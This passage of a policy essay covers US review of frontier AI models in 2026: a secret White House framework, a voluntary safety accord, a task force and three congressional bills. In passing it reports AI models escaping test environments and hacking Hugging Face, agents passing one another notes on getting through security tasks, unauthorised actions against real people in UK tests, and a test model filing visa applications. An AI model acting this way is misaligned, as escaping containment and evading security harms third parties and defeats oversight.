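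On the available evidence, early access did work like a licence. Altman told his own staff that officials were approving each customer, and he had little reason to exaggerate their role. It is less certain that OpenAI needed permission for the general release. Conner's larger claim about a licensing system holds only if other developers would face the same demands, and one launch is not enough to establish that.

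### What would settle the question

A record of what officials told OpenAI before 26 June would help most in judging whether the request was voluntary. If Lutnick or another official had raised the possibility of export controls, it would be hard to call the request voluntary. If officials had made clear that OpenAI could decline without consequences, Conner's case would be much weaker.

The lists of partners could also show whether officials turned down any names and, if so, whether OpenAI kept those customers out or let them in anyway. The company's internal schedule would show whether it had settled on 9 July before CAISI finished testing, or had finished its own work earlier and was waiting for an answer.

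Whether officials were acting as a licensing authority depends on whether they made the "many changes" Altman mentioned a condition of release. If OpenAI could have rejected the changes and still launched on the same day, the talks were closer to the voluntary testing that CAISI already offered.

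## The unpublished review framework and those left outside it

On 3 August 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, a White House official told reporters that the voluntary review framework required by the June order was "complete by the deadline" of 1 August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went through the document with invited companies and told them that the government did not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them afterwards.

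### Who wrote the framework and who saw it

The June order gave the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. By August Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick were leading it together, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The White House had not put a single department or official in charge. The NSA's director decided which models were covered, so a developer could ask about that, but it had no obvious person to ask about the rest of the process.

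Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft of the framework in late July and sent back edits, according to Fortune (2026), citing Politico. A White House official said the administration was dealing with "many more" companies than those three. Neither the companies nor the government has published the edits, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three asked for clearer rules, lighter rules or terms that suited their own products. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about the industry's influence on the text.

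The 4 August meetings with the National Cyber Director's office were held at the White House. 高 reports that more than ten companies attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) says that "a variety of smaller companies" also attended, but does not name them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. Axios refers to several meetings that day, which may explain the difference. Nolan reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

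The attendees probably did not agree to a final text. Forlini's sources described the document as the current draft and said that attendees had discussed holding another event about it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that some people in the industry complained of receiving little guidance on how the framework would work, while others answered that officials meant it to change as the technology developed. So even a company that read the rules in August could not be sure they would still apply to a model it planned to launch in December.

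### What a developer would have to do

The framework was supposed to fill in what the order had left open. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) outlines its contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings, and Nolan's source confirmed part of that outline.

| Part of the review | The June order | The framework, as sources described it | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What counts as "state-of-the-art" or a "national security risk" |
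| Timing | Up to 30 days of government access before release to trusted partners | Companies should submit models that are close to launch | How long the partner stage lasts |
| Security | Protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whether a developer's own staff must stop using the model |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration take part | Who has the last word if they disagree |
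| Trusted partners | The government and the developer choose them together | No names reported | Whether foreign governments can qualify |

The order had already made the cyber test and its threshold secret, so the drafters may have deliberately left the precise meaning of the undefined terms to the classified part. Even then, a developer would still have to ask officials whether its model was covered. "National security risk" is also broader than cyber ability. It could include help with biological weapons, for example, which the order's test does not measure.

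Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This makes the government more likely to test the version the public gets. But a developer that learns of a serious problem just before launch has less time to fix it, and delaying sales of a finished model by a month is expensive.

The limits on employees could be even harder on a developer. Nolan reads them as restricting a company's own staff from using its model while the federal government evaluates it. That would be a considerable burden, because developers use their unreleased models in their own work. A milder reading is that only employees who need access may have it, with each use logged. This reading fits the order's call for rules on "insider-risk", and a complete ban would make it hard for engineers to answer the reviewers' questions. Companies outside the meetings could not check which reading was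 right.

There were good reasons to keep models in secure conditions. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mitchell reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Accidents also happened in government testing. Nolan reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its July tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

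A review just before release would also come too late to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in to early May, when agents working with an unreleased model began leaving one another notes about how to get through their security tasks. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a similar criticism of the framework, arguing that the leaked contents did not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety.

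### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Axios, it also includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting these models once they are released. The June order had described covered models by their cyber ability, so a company that releases open-weight models and had read only the order could have spent July preparing for a review that did not apply to it.

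Officials have not explained the exemption in public. There are practical reasons for it, since high-security storage and an initial release to selected partners make less sense for a model that anyone will soon be able to copy. Lobbying may also have played a part. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, sent staff to the meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump the week before, though nobody has reported what he asked for. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had reportedly argued through an open-weight coalition against early restrictions on models, saying that open models increase competition and strengthen cyber defence.

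The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on servers the company controlled or rented. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so testing before release is the last chance to keep a dangerous ability from spreading. The exemption also covers the models that Nolan says worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. But these companies would have had little reason to give unreleased models to American intelligence agencies under a voluntary scheme, so including open models would mainly have affected American firms.

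The exemption spared those firms a wait of up to 30 days and the cost of the security rules, which could help them catch up with the leaders. But companies working with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what that would involve. Some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that the government had examined. A bank choosing a model for security work, for instance, might treat the review as a mark of quality even though the government had not offered it as one.

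The exemption might not last, either. According to Mitchell's sources, officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering whether to bring open-weight models into the framework. A firm that starts training an open model under the exemption could find that the rules have changed by the time it is ready to publish. If officials didn't invite the firm to their next meeting, it would also have trouble learning of the change.

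### The reasons for secrecy

The White House gave no detailed public explanation. It declined to comment for Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and did not answer Semafor's questions about its reasons. The official who announced that the framework was complete told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reports two defences of the decision: national security and the changing nature of the document.

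Security is a strong reason to keep some parts of the framework secret. Publishing the test could show developers how to stay just below the threshold, and details of how the government stores unreleased models would help anyone trying to steal one. The list of trusted partners might show attackers which organisations to target. But the government could publish deadlines, each agency's duties and the way to challenge a decision without helping an attacker. The order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework, and officials showed the text to more than ten companies.

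Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Mitchell, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." He accepted there might be good reasons to classify the test itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling".

The fact that the document was still changing is a weaker reason for not publishing it, since agencies often publish drafts for comment, as CAISI has done with its technical guides. Officials may have wanted to avoid a public fight over each revision, or to keep the freedom to treat cases differently while they learned. That freedom is useful to a regulator facing a new technology, but it is also what critics feared most, because without a public text outsiders can't tell a sensible adjustment from a favour.

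According to Semafor, people in the industry also worried that firms not briefed on the framework would decline to take part because they knew too little about it. Officials told the invited companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework later in August. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it.

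### Legislators and outside groups ask for the rules

The first formal request came before the meetings, in a U.S. Senate letter of 3 August 2026. In it, the Democrats Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked the administration nine questions. They were reacting mainly to the export controls on Anthropic and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, and they accepted that officials might have had real security concerns in both cases.

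Beyond the text of the framework, the senators asked which laws officials would use to restrict a model, and how export controls on foreign staff inside the United States fitted with the June order. They wanted to know how a company could submit technical evidence, challenge a decision and get a restriction lifted. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that created unacceptable risk, and whether officials would treat developers with comparable models alike. They asked what legal basis officials have for requesting, formally or informally, that a developer change a model, and how the government records such requests. This included requests where officials raise the prospect of an export control if the developer does not comply. The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days.

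The senators also argued that unpredictable American rules would push customers towards Chinese models, but their evidence was thin. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos, but this does not show that customers moved. They also noted that the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused to help with the forensic work. Those refusals came from the developers' own safeguards. The senators suggested that developers were overcorrecting because they could not predict what the government would do, which is possible, but the letter contains no evidence of it.

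A broader group, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump on 9 September. The 26 other organisations that signed the letter included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. The groups accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework. They asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and argued that Congress needed them to write its own rules for frontier models.

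These groups disagree about how strict review should be. Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked in May that federal contracts depend on government approval, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was devising a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". They could sign the same letter because supporters and opponents of strict review both need to know the rules. No large AI developer signed it.

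Other critics used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, asked for a copy of the framework and argued that final agency decisions were "textbook public records". Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sent requests to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of participating companies. It also asked for the same information about Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that works with AI companies.

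Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) describes how agencies responded to its records requests. The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not acknowledge the requests within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to speed them up. The White House science office told the group to deliver its request another way. By 1 September no agency had produced a record, and Protect Democracy sued. It asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

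The group argued that outsiders had to act before an ordinary request would produce anything. California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, investors were committing money under rules they could not read, and independent evaluators were studying the same risks without knowing how the government measured them. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists supporting declarations, including one from California state senator Josh Becker. The group wanted an urgent order, so it had reason to stress the harm from delay. Its claim about legislators is the easiest to accept, because a state law that copied or contradicted a federal rule could create needless work for every developer it covered.

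### Whether secrecy favours the largest firms

The signatories of the September letter made an economic argument as well as a democratic one. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the rules meant for it, and could entrench those companies' models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same argument more bluntly.

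Part of the argument is well supported. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the talks. The three developers that edited the draft could point out a security rule they already met, or object to one that would disrupt their own launches. No other company is known to have had that opportunity. Companies invited in August could start arranging secure storage, access logs and cleared staff before their competitors learned from reporters that such rules existed. Large companies also kept their access afterwards. Five of the six firms that reporters named as attending signed the accord that the White House announced in September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

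But the framework puts most of its burdens on the same companies. It covers only advanced closed models, and Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside it. A small developer whose model will never be covered loses little by not knowing how the 30 days work, because it can launch when it likes, while OpenAI or Anthropic may have to hold back a finished model. Some smaller companies attended the meetings, and even those who read the text found that it did not define the models it covered. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Mitchell that nobody really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box".

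The division also doesn't follow company size exactly. Nvidia and Meta are very large companies that publish open-weight models, and both were included. The secrecy probably poses the greatest risk to firms developing closed models just behind the leaders. Such a firm's next release might cross the threshold, but the firm has to decide on launch dates, computing contracts and security staff before it knows. Under the June order, it can ask officials whether a model in development qualifies, but it must then disclose its plans to the government under confidentiality terms it may not have seen.

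Publishing the framework would solve only some of these problems. The near-frontier firm could prepare, and competitors could see whether the three developers had written themselves an advantage. Customers could still prefer a model that the government had examined, because that preference comes from the review itself. Smaller companies would still have no part in the next revision unless officials also asked for their comments.

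There is little direct evidence of harm to smaller firms. The reports describe these firms' worries but do not identify one that lost a contract or misjudged a launch because it had not seen the framework. Purchasing rules that required a completed review would be good evidence that the scheme was shaping the market, as would a case in which a smaller developer found out late that its model was covered. For now, the large developers' influence over the draft is better documented than any commercial benefit they got from its secrecy.

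### Allied governments

Foreign governments were also waiting to see the framework. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any of them could become trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond to several requests.

Britain had the most immediate interest, because its AI Security Institute had tested both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before their public launches. The institute depends on developers for early access to models. If the framework limits who may use a model during the 30-day American review, a developer might have to give it to the institute before or after that period. Earlier testing would mean handing over a less finished model, while later testing could delay the launch or leave the institute with little time. Even if the framework's text allowed sharing with an ally, a company might be unsure whether doing so would upset American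 officials.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that, as of 13 October, it was still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer is presumably in a document that the leading developers have read. Britain would have to get the answer from those companies or from Washington, and the framework may include nondisclosure terms that restrict what the companies can share.

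### Launches under the framework

The government has not published a list of the models it has reviewed, so the public record depends largely on what developers disclose. After the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6, Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reports. Both models launched before the framework was complete.

Protect Democracy told the court on 1 September that new frontier models were already going through the secret review. OpenAI had released its next major model, Astra, by 9 September, when Gold listed the launch among the reasons for growing pressure to publish the framework. If OpenAI had handed Astra over on the day of the White House meetings and officials had used the full window, the review would have ended on 3 September, leaving trusted partners less than a week to use the model before Gold's report.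 It is unclear from the dates alone whether this happened or whether OpenAI submitted Astra earlier, had a shorter review or skipped a stage.

Outsiders cannot judge how the review works in practice without knowing when each developer submitted its model, when officials finished and what changes they asked for. Publishing the dates would show whether the government was keeping to its 30 days and treating competitors alike, without revealing how to attack a computer system. On 13 October, ten weeks after the administration declared the framework complete, Conner reported that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

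## The September accord, the task force and the bills in Congress

The August review framework dealt with models one at a time, and only the companies that officials had briefed knew its contents. Officials and legislators also tried to set up something more permanent. By early December, the White House had a voluntary accord with six companies and a task force to follow it up. Members of Congress had made three serious proposals to let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

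### The draft order for a self-regulatory body

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, examines American stockbroking firms, fines them and can expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

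In summer 2026 the administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a body of this kind for companies that make state-of-the-art AI models. Two people who had seen the draft described it to The Information, which reported their account in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order stalled in August, the same month the White House declared its review framework complete.

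Such a body could have told developers who wrote the rules and where to take a complaint, which the June order did not. It could also have updated technical standards faster than Congress can amend a law. But the developers with the most advanced models would presumably have dominated it, so smaller firms would have complained about influence, as they did about the framework.

It would also have had a weaker legal basis than FINRA, whose powers rest on acts of Congress. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, but a president probably could not require AI developers to join a similar body by executive order alone. A developer that disliked a ruling could have left, unless officials had made membership a condition of something companies needed, such as federal contracts.

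### What six companies signed

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump published on his social network. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The list does not include Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, or Amazon, whose researchers found the flaw that led to the export controls on Anthropic.

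The accord provides for four layers of control over frontier models. The first is internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into computer systems on their own. That last point followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of their test environments.

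An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the White House task force, and the White House published them on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The first fell 28 days after that.

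| Layer | Commitment and date | What the date leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How demanding the standards must be, since they are internal to each company |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December | How independent the team is from the people who build and sell the model |
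| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December | When the auditor must finish |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January | Whether a company that aims to meet but does not has broken its word |

A company could meet all the December deadlines without changing how it trains or releases a model. OpenAI, for example, had already hired several private groups to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards before the model's launch, so it might only need to extend one of those contracts. The January deadline for internal standards is more demanding, but each company could meet it by adopting the rules it already has.

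The accord carries no penalty for missing a date. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

American companies with publicly traded shares have a similar arrangement for their accounts. Managers keep internal controls, an outside firm audits the books and an independent committee of the board oversees the auditors. But federal law makes this compulsory, a separate public board inspects the audit firms, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting rules to check against, while the accord's outside auditors will have to work from standards that each developer may not finish until a month after hiring them.

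The accord gives developers and the public some idea of what safety work to expect inside the six companies, but it does little to clarify pre-release review. None of its four layers involves submitting a model to the government or waiting for its answer, so a developer with a model near launch still had to deal with the June order's classified threshold and the unpublished framework.

### The Super Intelligence Force

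On 4 October Trump announced the task force that would later set the deadlines. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Trump said they would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Officials had invited a much narrower group to the August briefings.

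*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks as members. The task force therefore has members from every side of the May dispute, including the man whose call to Trump preceded the cancelled signing.

The task force's main job is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the period began on 15 October, when the members adopted a charter. It ends on 12 February 2027, after every deadline in the accord has passed, so the companies will be building controls before the government has decided on its own role.

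The members also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

Michael's role is awkward for Anthropic. He is a senior official in the department that designated the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides were still in court. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A company that reports its failures to an opponent in litigation has to trust him not to use them against it. Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed in May that officials recuse themselves from reviewing a developer's models during such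 disputes, but nobody adopted the idea.

The leaders warned companies that they would not put up with late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". They discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force is focusing on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

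This is probably the best guide to what would happen to a company that missed one of the accord's deadlines. The promise is voluntary, but the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and a developer that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one might give it grounds. Officials could also turn to export controls or government contracts. A company can't tell from the accord whether they would do any of this or simply agree to a new date.

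### Three bills in Congress

Legislation could settle more, but Congress moved slowly in 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three main proposals. It began as the part on frontier models in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They and four colleagues introduced that part as a separate bill on 23 July, as announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, going from draft to bill took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER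 Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Trahan has since revised it.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The same week, two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

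All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), with some detail on the July version of the FRONTIER Act from the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
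| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Is approval needed before release? | No | Yes, for advanced models | Models must meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |
| What can the government stop? | In the July version, development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval | The release of an unacceptably dangerous model, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |

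The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and any later substantial modification, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold and, like the order, the bill could miss a dangerous model trained with less computation. The bill puts developers that spend more on AI in higher tiers, counting their spending and that of affiliated companies over the previous 36 months. A developer could use its own records to work out whether and how the bill applies to it, which it cannot do under the June order.

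The July bill would also set limits on an emergency power. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order that lapses after about 45 days, or a final order that generally lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed. The attorney general would enforce orders through a federal court in Washington, which would have to act quickly. A company that broke an order could face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. Anthropic took in more than $180 million a day between July and September, so a large developer might worry more about the prison terms than the fines.

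Under these rules Commerce could have kept Anthropic's models offline for 18 days, as it did in June, but only if the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that mostly led to flaws other models could also find would probably not have met that test. Anthropic would also have known from the first day when the order would expire.

### Government testers or private ones

The bills' sponsors disagree about whether the government should do the testing itself. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, endorsed the July bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argued that perfect rules written in advance would not work for a technology that changes so fast. He wanted "a competitive market of independent verifiers" answerable for real-world outcomes.

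The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) leans instead towards government testing. The think tank's paper, a commentary on an earlier blueprint for mandatory CAISI evaluations, argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. But mandatory evaluation by CAISI works only if the centre can keep up with every frontier release.

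The SAFE draft requires CAISI to place evaluators in every company, which it almost certainly could not do on its present small budget. Unless CAISI got more money and staff, companies would have to wait for evaluators. Private verifiers could grow faster because developers could presumably pay them, but that would give them a reason to keep developers happy. Much would then depend on whether the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would have licensed the verifiers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection from the trade group NetChoice that the draft's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk.

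### What the bills would settle for developers

The MONITOR Act would impose the clearest form of licensing. Hashim and colleagues describe it as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". That fairly describes how OpenAI's restricted launch worked, though the White House denies that companies need its permission. For developers, formal licensing could be an improvement if it came with written criteria and a deadline for decisions, but without a deadline it would be worse than what they had in 2026, when GPT-5.6 waited 13 days.

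The FRONTIER Act requires less of developers, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company could pass its audit and still not know what would lead the commerce secretary to intervene.

The SAFE draft goes furthest. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, not only before public release, which would address the criticism that models are reviewed too late under the August framework. CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the draft could in effect ban AI research that runs without people.

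Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. Even if Trump signed it in January 2027, most of its duties would not begin until July 2028, and until then the emergency powers would be the most important part of the law. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem, because AI is advancing so quickly. Developers might welcome the time to prepare. But officials would have to write the safety standards during those months, and until they finished, companies would know that strict rules were coming without knowing what they were.

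A new law would also have to address existing export law. The June order ruled out a licence under its own terms, but Commerce used export law against Anthropic ten days later. If Congress creates a careful process for blocking models but leaves export controls available for the same purpose, officials in a hurry could use those controls to bypass the process.

Little time is left to pass any of the three proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to start again with any bill it has not passed. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan. But Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Of the three proposals, only the SAFE draft has a Republican backer. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still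 talking.

### Whether federal law should override state law

The most disputed part of the Great American AI Act was preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a clause that would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

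The sponsors narrowed the clause in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but states would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. By December, none of the three proposals would have overridden stronger state laws. This change may be connected with Obernolte's absence from the revised bill, since he had originally argued for the bill partly because it would set a uniform national standard.

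Londono (2026) argues for preemption in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary on a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell. He thinks a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws with a single law. He says experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies took the opposite position in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They asked for mandatory standards set by the government, independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

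Both sides agree that a national standard would be useful, but they disagree about whether it would be strong enough to justify giving up the state laws, and about how far to trust Congress to keep it up to date. If Congress passed a weak law and then didn't update it for years, preemption would stop the states from compensating with their own laws.

Preempting state laws would remove developers' uncertainty about which state rules they must follow and what legislatures will add next. It would not have prevented the main disruptions of 2026, because federal officials took Fable 5 offline and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and state law played no part in either decision. Companies that want predictable launches need limits on federal discretion at least as much as protection from state rules.

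### What the developers want

Anthropic has asked for the strictest rules. Two days before the export controls, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party and for the government to have the power to block models that fail. Of the three proposals, the MONITOR Act comes closest to this, because it combines independent verifiers with a requirement for approval. Under such a law, Anthropic would have known in June who could withdraw Fable 5 and on what evidence. The law would not settle the hard technical question of what counts as failing, or affect the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military contracts.

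The position suits Anthropic commercially. No other developer lost as much to improvised decisions in 2026, and Anthropic already invests heavily in testing, so a rule requiring its rivals to do the same would cost it relatively little. The proposal could still be sincere, since Anthropic has also asked for a power that could keep its own products off the market.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing in 2023. The company now favours a federal standard based on the points where state laws are converging. CSIS sees a consensus forming around requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks that explain how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. A national requirement would specify what OpenAI must publish and could spare it from preparing different documents for different states.

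Publishing a framework is much less demanding than getting a licence, and OpenAI already has a framework. If the federal standard overrode state law, it would also protect the company from stricter state laws in future. But a disclosure rule would not settle how OpenAI should respond the next time the White House asks it to hold back a launch. The company objected to that process becoming permanent, so it has reason to want more from Congress than the rules the states have in common.

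Google prefers an independent auditing body. This would settle who tests developers' models, and an administration would find it harder to use such a body against a company it disliked. Google could also avoid giving unreleased models to intelligence agencies, provided the government accepted the auditors' results instead of running its own tests. For everyone else, the most important question is whether the body could stop a release or only report to someone who could. If the large developers financed it and supplied its experts, it would have the same weakness as the self-regulatory organisation in the stalled draft order.

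The accord already commits Google and the other signatories to outside auditors. Two weeks before the signing, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation could make independent monitors "a requirement of all companies". Developers that accept the cost of audits have a commercial reason to agree, because without a law a competitor could save money by refusing audits.

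Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have reportedly concentrated on opposing early restrictions on open-weight models. The August framework exempts these models, but officials might withdraw the exemption while a developer is still training one. A permanent exemption in law would remove that risk. All three companies would benefit, because Meta publishes open models, Microsoft rents out the computing power to run them, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains or uses them.

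An exemption would leave the government with very little power over exempt models, because once a developer had published the weights, even an emergency order like the one in the July FRONTIER Act could not retrieve them.

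## Countries and industries where review before release has settled rules

The bills in Congress would write the review of AI models into law. China has had written rules for public AI services since 2023, and in the United States the FDA has reviewed high-risk medical devices since 1976. Companies in both systems must undergo review, but they know far more about its terms than American AI developers did in 2026. Their experience gives some evidence on whether companies react to review itself or to not knowing what it involves.

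### Who has to register in China

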